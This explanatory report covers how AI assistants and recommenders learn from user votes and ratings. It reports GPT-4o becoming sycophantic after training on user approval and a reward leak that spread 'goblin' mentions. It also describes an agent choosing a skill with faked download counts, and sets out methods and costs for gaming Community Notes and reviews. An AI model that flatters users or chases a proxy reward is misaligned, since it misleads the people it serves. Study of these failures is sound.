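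A/B tests also average over people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven of them, and even a serious effect on all seven would hardly change the average.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to take expert testers' impressions more seriously. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit everyone, and planned to offer several.

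### How one personality's reward spread goblins

Training for Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT later offered, caused an odder problem. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed until the words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

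A breakdown by personality then suggested that the source was Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained Nerdy with a reward for playful language, and it compared the scores this reward gave to different answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without either word.

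OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins also rose in answers without those instructions. They started from a much lower level there but grew during training by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, some of the model's own answers became examples for later training, and the goblins in those examples made the model more likely to mention them again. An assistant might similarly count its own claims as confirmed when users repeat them.

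In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered words for creatures out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Riedl, a researcher interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2026), says companies commit a whole data centre to training for months and may discover an unwanted habit only long afterwards.

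The Nerdy case shows that a developer can't keep a preference within a group simply by rewarding it only for that group. If a developer rewarded answers without tables for screen-reader users, everyone else might start to see fewer tables too. Storing the preference outside the model and retrieving it only for the people it concerns avoids this kind of leak. The case is not evidence about how people vote, because the reward for Nerdy did not come from user votes.

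### What a company's own account can establish

Only OpenAI could have counted mentions of goblins by personality setting or known which reward signals it had changed, so its reports are the best available evidence of what it did. Its admissions are more believable because they embarrass the company. Users could also see for themselves when the flattering model was released and withdrawn.

The causes are less certain. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o failure an early assessment, and said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. To isolate the effect of the vote-based signal, the company would have to train and compare versions with different combinations of changes, and even three changes give eight combinations. The goblins report has stronger evidence, because it compares answers to the same tasks and tracks the habit during training with and without the Nerdy instructions.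 But OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical model without the suspect reward, which would have been the most direct test.

A company also chooses what to leave out of its reports. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery before the GPT-4o release. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would think the warning had been much vaguer than it was.

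OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the same investigation that the company kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which flattered users less, didn't replace it as the default until August.

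Two published failures can't show how often training on votes goes wrong, because companies can report only the failures they notice. "Goblin" is a rare word that is easy to count, and GPT-4o's flattery was so strong that users mocked it within hours. If votes made an assistant slightly too ready to say that small museums were closed, the company would have no single word to look for and might not notice.

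## Field evidence from recommender and rating systems

Film services and online shops have used some customers' ratings to make recommendations to others for about three decades. Many of these ratings are public, and researchers have shared large sets of them, so outsiders can check much of what happened. OpenAI's reports on flattery and goblins depend more on what the company chose to admit.

### How collaborative filtering fills in missing ratings

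Matrix factorization, a common form of collaborative filtering, starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, because nobody has seen everything. The method gives each film a base score, and gives every user and film one or more taste numbers. With one taste number each,

predicted rating = film's base score + user's number × film's number

In this invented example, *The Heist* is a thriller, the other three films are documentaries, and question marks show missing ratings:

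| User | The Heist | Glacier | Volcano | Beekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Priya | 5 | ? | 2 | 2 |
| Jonas | 3 | 4 | 4 | ? |
| Omar | 3 | 4 | ? | 4 |
| Leo | ? | 5 | ? | ? |

The first four rows fit exactly if *The Heist* has a base score of 4 and a taste number of 1, each documentary has a base score of 3 and a taste number of −1, Maya and Priya have taste numbers of 1, and Jonas and Omar have taste numbers of −1. The prediction for Jonas and *Beekeepers* is then 3 + (−1)(−1), or 4. The method needs only the pattern of ratings, not information about what the films contain.

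A taste number of −2 would fit Leo's only rating exactly, but one rating could be a fluke. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for large taste numbers, λ times the square of the number, to the squared errors that the computer minimizes. If Leo has given 5 to n documentaries and the films' numbers stay fixed, his taste number is

−2n/(n + λ)

With λ = 4 and one rating, this is −0.4. The predictions are 3.6 for *The Heist* and 3.4 for *Beekeepers*, so the system recommends the thriller to someone whose only rating is a high one for a documentary. After the user gives a second documentary a 5, the predictions are 3.3 and 3.7, and the system recommends *Beekeepers*. The fraction n/(n + λ) is the same weight as in partial pooling.

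The penalty also favours films with many ratings if it applies to base scores. Suppose the average film scores 3.5. A documentary with three ratings of 5 gets a base score of 4.1, while a blockbuster with 3,000 ratings averaging 4.3 stays at 4.3.

Rating more films may not help a user whose taste few others share. Real systems describe each user's taste with many numbers, but they choose what those numbers represent to reduce the total error over all ratings, and most ratings are of popular films. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that popular items get more updates during training and therefore more weight. If fifty people in a million care whether a film has audio description, adding a number for that preference would barely reduce the total error.

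### Popularity bias by user group

*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues, 2019) measured how far recommendations drifted from what users had watched. It used about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens, and counted the 20% of films with the most ratings as popular. "Niche" users were the fifth with the smallest share of popular films among their ratings, and more than half the films they had rated were not popular. For the "blockbuster" fifth, on average more than 85% of the films they had rated were popular.

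Each algorithm recommended ten films to each user. For each group, Abdollahpouri and colleagues then calculated

change in popularity = (R − P)/P

A film's popularity is the share of all users who have rated it. P is the average popularity of the films the group had rated, and R is the average popularity of the films recommended to it. All the algorithms except random choice increased the share of popular films for every group, and the change in popularity was largest for niche users. Niche users had rated more films than the other groups, so a lack of data doesn't explain this.

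The formula exaggerates the difference between groups. If everyone got films that 30% of users had rated, the change would be 200% for a group whose usual films had been rated by 10%, but only 50% for a group at 20%. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may have counted as niche because they had run out of popular films to rate. But accuracy doesn't require all of the bias, since they tuned the algorithms to be about equally precise and one of them, SVD++, came much closer to each group's usual mix.

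Recommenders built on language models can use a film's description, so they depend less on other people's ratings. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they often show less popularity bias than older systems, but can also amplify it. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared models' correct and incorrect predictions for common and rare items, and found that popularity bias remained. An assistant that recommends museums from descriptions might therefore treat small ones more fairly than a ranking by visits would, but a developer would need to test this.

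### When recommendations create the next round of data

Suppose two equally good museums have 11 and 10 recorded visits, and an assistant lists the busier one first. If 80 of the next 100 visitors choose whichever is listed first, the totals become 91 and 30. A system trained on those totals would treat the first museum as strongly preferred, although the assistant's list order caused almost all of the difference.

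*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated this loop and found that it made users' choices more alike, and that the users whose choices became most alike tended to benefit least from the recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, modelled an online shop that regularly retrained its recommender. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but purchases across all customers became less varied and concentrated on a few popular items. For example, someone who used to buy only crime novels might add the same bestselling cookbook and biography as everyone else. A developer who checked only whether each user saw more variety would miss the overall narrowing.

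It is less certain that the loop makes people more alike than ideal recommendations would. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) tried to replicate the 2017 result and found that it depended on which pairs of users the researchers compared. By the original measure, every recommender made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, but when the researchers paired users with similar true preferences, matrix factorization made them less alike.

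### Two experiments on following the crowd

A song may be popular because it is good or because people chose it after seeing that it was already popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts separated these explanations in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

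In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, people who saw the download counts saw the songs sorted by number of downloads. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and sorting by popularity increased the inequality. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and reviews.

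*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, showed people the songs' popularity in reverse order. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the same effect on a working news site where readers voted on comments. Over five months, the experiment randomly gave some comments a false first vote, up or down. According to MIT News, it covered 101,281 comments. A false positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. But after a false negative vote, other readers tended to correct the rating.

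That correction may not happen with an assistant. Readers could still see and judge a comment with an unfair negative vote, but a false report that a place has closed keeps away the people who could correct it.

### Counting users who have already seen the answer

The 32% from the news site doesn't show how much to discount agreement from users who have read the assistant's answer, because the likelihood ratio of their reports depends on how readily people agree with a wrong answer compared with a right one.

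Suppose that 50% of visitors who haven't seen the assistant's answer would say the museum is closed on Mondays if it is, and 5% would say so if it isn't. Each such report then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If seeing the answer raised both figures by 32%, to 66% and 6.6%, the ratio would still be 10. But if the answer persuaded a tenth of the people who would not otherwise have said the museum was closed, whether or not it was, the figures would become 55% and 14.5%, and the ratio would fall to 3.8. Starting from a 2% probability that the museum is closed on Mondays, three reports from people who had seen the answer would raise it to 53%, compared with 95% for three reports from people who hadn't.

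A developer can measure this effect by copying the experiments' design. The assistant could ask a random group of users what they found before telling them anything, and compare their reports with those of users who saw its answer first. The comparison should include some answers the developer knows are wrong. The developer could then give less weight to confirmations from users who had seen the answer, and count the first group's reports separately. Someone who has just found a door locked is probably harder to influence than someone choosing a song, so the right reduction in weight for factual reports may be small.

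### How many reviews are fake

Review sites publish how many fakes they catch. Tripadvisor (2025) identified 2.7 million fraudulent reviews among the 31.1 million submitted in 2024, or about 9%. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million in 2024, when users posted 61 million, according to TechInformed. It removed 7.8 million in 2025, more than one in ten, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Samantaray's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (2026) reports that Google blocked or removed more than 292 million Maps reviews in 2025 and published over a billion. The 292 million includes reviews that broke any of Google's rules, not only fakes.

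These figures leave out undetected fakes, so a rise may mean more fraud or better detection. Tripadvisor's count more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but a company vice president told CNBC its detection was getting stronger, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, avoided this problem by watching sellers buy the reviews. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and recorded about 1,500 products over nine months. They found about 23 groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each, although some people belonged to several. Reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and got their money back. For about 15% of products, they also got a commission, averaging $6.24.

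The products whose sellers bought fake reviews had a slightly higher average rating than comparable products, and many already had a large number of reviews, though almost none came from well-known brands. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated that, on average, 47% of these products' reviews were fake. They defined quality as the chance that a genuine reviewer would have a five-star experience, and estimated it at 0.41 for these products and 0.64 for those whose sellers didn't buy reviews.

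On Tripadvisor, 54% of the fraud in 2024 came from people praising a business they owned, worked for or were otherwise connected to. Sellers of fake reviews have also begun to use AI. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator alleged that one provider had supplied about 100 businesses with fake-review services, including AI-written reviews and paid reviewers recruited on Telegram (AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026)).

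Most of the people in the Facebook groups used real accounts. Sellers wanted American reviewers with a real history on Amazon, so checking that each account belonged to a different person would not have excluded these reviewers. The median product cost about $24. For about $240 worth of goods, a rival attraction could get ten such people to falsely confirm that a museum was closed, enough to meet a quorum of ten separate people.

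### How well the filters work

Amazon deleted about half the reviews of the products in the study, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He and colleagues' shorter account of the same research, reports that a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars once its seller started recruiting reviewers. Weekly sales rose from about 16 to 20. Eight weeks after recruitment stopped, the average rating of new reviews had fallen from 4.4 to 4.1, and one-star reviews had become much more common.

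Some sellers also cut prices or advertised more when they bought reviews, which could explain part of the rise in sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the deletion got little benefit, so their products served as a comparison group. Buying reviews at other times improved a product's sales rank by about 16%. The comparison also shows that a filter can remove much of the benefit if it acts quickly.

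A filter can't rely on the wording of a review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people distinguished real reviews from machine-written fakes with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. Reviewers' other activity is more useful. Gandhi and colleagues identified likely buyers of fake reviews by looking for products that shared an unusual number of reviewers. The consumer organization Which? found a business on Trustpilot with a near-perfect score from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed nothing else. An assistant could look for similar patterns in users' reports, but a first-time report is weak grounds for suspicion when most honest visitors have only one closure to report.

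### Inflated download counts for agent skills

AI agents now have marketplaces where people share "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), these marketplaces admit skills based on combined signals of usefulness and moderation rather than a single test score. One user's work can then spread to thousands of others because it appears popular.

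In early 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly raised the download count of a harmless test skill for the assistant OpenClaw (then called Clawdbot) to more than 4,000. The Stack reports that developers in seven countries installed the skill before he ended the experiment.

In March, the security company Silverfort did something similar on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace. The site limited how often it counted downloads by the same user, but a programming mistake let the researchers get around the limit. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that their skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars, it also chose theirs, explaining that the skill had the highest score. The download count contributed to that score. ClawHub's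 developers fixed the mistake within 24 hours.

Both cases were demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals do this. Silverfort also sells security software, and the 3,900 runs may have come from far fewer people. Even so, false popularity attracted real use, as it had in the music experiment, and having an agent make the choice didn't prevent this. A marketplace should at least keep the download count separate from any judgement that a skill is safe.

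### What the remedies cost

Developers can correct for past recommendations by reweighting the data. If a system showed one film to 80% of users and another to 20%, each rating of the first film could get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each rating of the second a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The cost is a less certain estimate. A standard formula for the effective sample size of weighted data is

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

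With 80 ratings of the first film and 20 of the second, this gives 200²/625 = 64, so the 100 ratings carry as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) tested a causal correction in simulations. The correction made users' experiences less alike where the feedback loop had made them more alike, but it made them more alike in a setting where the loop had not. A developer therefore needs to find out whether the loop is causing a problem before correcting for it.

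Exploration means occasionally recommending something the system would not normally choose, to learn about it. If ordinary recommendations please 30% of users and random ones please 10%, making 5% of recommendations random lowers satisfaction by one percentage point. That may be worthwhile for films or museums, but an assistant shouldn't give random answers about opening hours. The equivalent for factual claims is to check some that the assistant would otherwise have accepted or ignored.

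Hiding the counts prevents people from copying the crowd. In the music experiment, this made success less unequal and more predictable. But it also withheld useful information, since the best songs rarely did very badly even when people could see the counts. A system could instead hide the count only until a user has voted, which would withhold less information.

Removing fake reviews also costs money, and the site's owner may have little reason to spend it. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that fake reviews cost shoppers about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price, but that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating them. An assistant's developer could face a similar conflict if it earned money from recommendations.

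### Where a film rating differs from a factual claim

Two people can give a film one star and five stars without either being wrong, and the average of three may be a useful summary. But if half of users say a museum is open on Mondays and half say it is closed, an average is useless. The assistant needs to find out whether they went to different entrances, went in different months, or belonged to different kinds of group.

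Collaborative filtering is also designed to give different people different answers. An assistant that used it for facts might tell Maya that the museum was open and Jonas that it was closed, because people with tastes like theirs had said so. Similarity between users is relevant only when a fact applies to some users and not others, such as opening hours for school visits.

In the fake-review studies, disappointed buyers brought the ratings down after sellers stopped paying for reviews. That correction required many later customers to try the product, and users' reports to an assistant often lack a similar check. For example, a small museum may have only a few visitors who ever mention its hours, so one false report could stand for months.

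An assistant can often check facts with someone who knows them. On Google Maps, people suggested 80 million updates to opening hours, contact details and other business information in 2025, and Google blocked 79 million edits as inaccurate or unverified. In April 2026, it began emailing owners about important suggested edits before publishing them, as Samantaray describes. Owners can confirm facts such as whether a museum opens on Mondays, but they are poor judges of whether their own museum is worth visiting.

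## Field evidence from Community Notes

Community Notes, X's programme of user-written corrections to posts, uses the same kind of model as a film recommender. It estimates each rater's leanings and subtracts their effect from the ratings, whereas a recommender would cater to them. It shows a note to everyone only if enough support remains, which in practice means that people who usually disagree with each other must find the note helpful.

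### How X scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts each rating as

predicted rating = general constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions lie on a single axis, which the model infers from who has agreed with whom in the past. The axis has no preset meaning, but Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) say in *Gaming Consensus* that it typically corresponds to political orientation. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts approval, so that approval adds little to the note's helpfulness score.

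According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's main model displays a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its position is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass other checks, such as having at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. X recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status after two weeks. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to display notes with fewer ratings.

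The main model penalizes large numbers, and for helpfulness this has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that found the note no use at all. If r is the average amount left in k ratings after subtracting the other terms, then

helpfulness = r × k/(k + 9)

This is partial pooling again, except that estimates are pulled toward zero instead of the population's mean. A note with few ratings therefore scores low even if everyone who rated it approved.

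### Ninety approvals against thirty

Suppose that the constant and the rater's leniency add up to 0.3 for everyone, and that every rater's position is either 0.5 or −0.5. An approval is then 0.7 above what the constant and leniency predict. With the raters' numbers held fixed, X's penalties give these results:

| Ratings | Helpfulness | Note's position | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 approvals from one side | 0.30 | 0.74 | No |
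| 1,000 approvals from one side | 0.31 | 0.77 | No |
| 15 approvals from each side | 0.54 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 approvals from each side | 0.40 | 0 | Only just |
| 45 approvals from one side, 45 rejections from the other | 0.18 | 0.93 | No |

Finding a note's two numbers amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' positions. The slope is the note's position, and the line's height at position zero is its helpfulness. When all the ratings come from position 0.5, they determine the line's height there but not at zero. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on position, so the model attributes more of the support to the raters' leanings. Of the 0.7 to be explained in the first row, 0.37 goes to the shared position and 0.30 to helpfulness. More approvals from that side can't raise the score above 0.31.

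Selvam and colleagues showed that a "not helpful" rating can increase a note's score. If all the other raters are on one side and approve, a rejection from somebody further out on the same side can tilt the line so that it is higher at zero.

### How accurate the notes are and what they change

In the best-known check of accuracy, medical professionals judged notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to a summary by X's own team, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Note writers can cite plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so the figure may not hold for notes on a breaking story or a local dispute.

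Notes also seem to slow the spread of the posts they correct. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with statistical stand-ins built from posts that didn't, and found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Another study found an average reduction in spread of about 60%. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that a later analysis by the same researchers found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

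These results conflict less than they seem to, because the later analysis examined the introduction of the whole programme, not just the posts that got a note. Laprevotte cites evidence that a note typically appears after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. Cutting the remaining 20% by 46% reduces the post's total engagement by only about 9%, and most misleading posts never get a note.

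### Why most notes never appear

Of the 1.85 million notes in X's public data in January 2025, only 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% were rated unhelpful, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the notes X displayed took an average of 26 hours to appear. It also cites a finding that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never had one shown.

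Some of these notes failed because the two sides disagreed. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, using data on political positions in 13 countries. The algorithm found the main political divide in different countries, so it displayed too few notes on the most divisive subjects, including elections. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the company NewsGuard found that X's notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims it examined (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

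Many other notes stopped getting ratings before they had enough. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and found about 530,000 waiting notes that met every condition except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them had high enough approval but too few ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings that counted after their first day.

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters and reached a similar conclusion. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40% under all the conditions tested, even though every rater was honest. The two simulations also differed in other ways, but missing ratings probably explain most of the gap.

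Laprevotte proposed a rule that relies less on volume. It displays a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as good, on eight measures, as that behind five notes X has already displayed. On 857,256 notes from late 2025 and 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X displayed. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, and 86% of these ratings were favourable for the added notes, the same share as for notes that only X's system chose. The rule would have displayed the notes that both systems chose sooner, by a median of less than an hour.

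### Blocking and pushing notes together

In one case, a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note, which corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. The timing suggests the appeal worked, but notes also lose helpful status when ordinary ratings come in.

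Removing a displayed note seems much easier than getting a waiting one displayed. In Laprevotte's simulations of the main model, a single established account could remove 24% of displayed notes, and five could remove 66%. Five such accounts could get only 4% of waiting notes displayed, though twenty could get 67% displayed. Many displayed notes score barely above the threshold, so one rejection is enough to remove them.

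Truong and colleagues found in simulations that raters can suppress helpful notes without coordinating. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down any note they thought helpful, none of the notes that deserved to be displayed were shown. X removes raters who often disagree with the final result, but above that share the bad raters had shifted the result itself, so the filter stopped catching them.

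An attacker who wants to promote a note can also fake the disagreement that the rule requires. An account's position depends only on its past ratings, so an attacker can use one account to rate old notes as a left-wing user would and another to rate them as a right-wing user would. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes this way, and the accounts spread across most of the axis. If all of an attacker's accounts then approve the same note, the model counts this as agreement between opponents. With fewer than ten well-placed ratings, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold. Selvam and colleagues estimated that promoting one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten prepaid phone plans.

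Those calculations cover only the main model, and X has other defences, including a search for groups of accounts that often rate the same notes. Several of the researchers work for X, and the study led X to add another safeguard. X recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, and the cost would rise to about $3,000.

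### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but people still do all the rating. By June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's team produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. It deletes its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed per day has grown 86% since AI writers were introduced. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person.

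In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI's notes higher on average, even though the notes were labelled as AI-written. The advantage was about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among centrists and smaller among raters nearer the political extremes.

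Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of notes written by people. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

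None of this measures whether the notes were true. X's team trained one of its writing models on what contributors had found helpful, and uses another model to discard drafts they would probably reject. Raters' approval is therefore a training target, as hearts were for Meta's chatbot, and a model might learn to sound neutral and well sourced more reliably than it learns to be right. There is no sign yet that this has happened. But when one system writes half of what people see, its mistakes are likely to be similar, and a rater who looks at one note at a time would have trouble noticing the pattern.

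### Adoption by other platforms

TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features, and Meta has gone furthest, replacing its professional fact-checkers in the United States with one. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same requirement for agreement between people who have disagreed before. Contributors need an account more than six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor login, and their ratings count only after they have submitted ten ratings. A note doesn't reduce how many people see the post it is attached to.

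Meta's system has also displayed only about 6% of proposed notes. Laprevotte, citing a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board, describes it as too slow and too open to manipulation to expand to other countries. By September, Meta was testing it in 16 Latin American countries but was not yet displaying notes there. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviews the system's record in the US midterms and finds that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals.

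### The same rule inside an assistant

Suppose ninety supporters of one party tell an assistant that the other party's candidate has withdrawn from an election. If the assistant counted votes, they would easily meet a quorum. Under the rule from Community Notes, they would produce a score of 0.30, and the assistant would not repeat the claim to anyone else. Discounting them makes sense because people on the same side often get their news from the same places. When an assistant has no record of where its users heard something, agreement between opponents is a rough sign that their reports are independent, though both sides may have read the same mistaken headline.

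The rule is a poor fit for the museum. Whether it closes on Mondays has nothing to do with politics, so the model would have no leanings to subtract and would just require a minimum number of approvals. In the example above, that minimum was twelve unanimous approvals, six from each side, and a small museum might never get twelve raters. Three or four independent visitors were enough in the Bayesian calculation.

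A true claim that one side rejects does even worse. If 45 people on one side approve it, at least 22 of 45 on the other side must also approve it before it passes. Suppose the claim is that an official count confirmed an election's winner, and the loser's supporters would reject it whether or not it was true. Their rejections then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't affect the assistant's belief, but the rule treats them as a reason to withhold the claim. An assistant can avoid this by checking the official count. The rule is more useful for contested claims that no outside source can settle. For those, it is often right to withhold a shared belief and describe the disagreement.

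The rule protects a minority only if the axis separates it from the other raters. Suppose 100 people rate the claim that a table is the clearest way to show prices, and ten of them reject it. If those ten are the only raters on their side of the axis, the score is 0.22 and the claim fails. But if they are screen-reader users, split evenly between left and right, the model treats their objections as unrelated. The score is then 0.55, and the assistant adopts the claim for everyone. The claim could pass even if screen-reader users made up a quarter of the raters and all of them rejected it.

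A second axis might reveal such a group if the group was large enough. But X uses a single axis partly because extra ones may pick up differences in writing style, tone or humour, and the algorithm would then require agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't. A developer who already knows that tables cause trouble for screen readers can more simply require approval from screen-reader users before making tables their default.

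## Survey evidence on majority and minority preferences

Asking screen-reader users for approval can stop an assistant from making tables its default, but it doesn't settle what everyone should get instead, and more data may not either.

Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer style A and 30 prefer style B. If a developer trains a model to maximize a single score based on their votes, A scores higher and everyone gets A. With a million votes, the developer would know the 70% figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but everyone would still get A. Now suppose that when A is chosen over B, each person in the majority gains 1 and each person in the minority loses 5. Giving everyone A then changes total welfare by 70 × 1 − 30 × 5 = −80, so B would have been the better choice. The same is true whenever the minority's loss per person is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the majority's gain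 per person. This calculation assumes that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, which is open to dispute, but a simple vote doesn't measure the size of either.

### Training on preferences as a Borda count

The usual way to train on preferences is to show raters pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and fit one score to each answer so that higher-scoring answers win more often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways that aren't recorded in the model's input, this method ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

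Suppose 70 of 100 users rank a table first, then a list, short prose and long prose. The other 30 use screen readers and rank the list first, then short prose, long prose and the table.

| Answer | Preferred to the table | Preferred to the list | Preferred to short prose | Preferred to long prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| List | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |

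The list wins, although 70% of users prefer the table. If the developer leaves out long prose, the list's average falls to 65% and the table wins. The developer can therefore change the result by adding an answer that nobody ranks first. With all four answers included, the majority could also make the table win by pretending to like lists least. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport in this way.

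Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the assistant mention the grants less, which saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of their chance to go. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people always choose the answer they like better, no method can reliably recover average welfare from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The standard method does rank answers correctly if the hidden differences between raters follow the same random pattern for every answer, but that condition fails here because the grants matter enormously to a few people.

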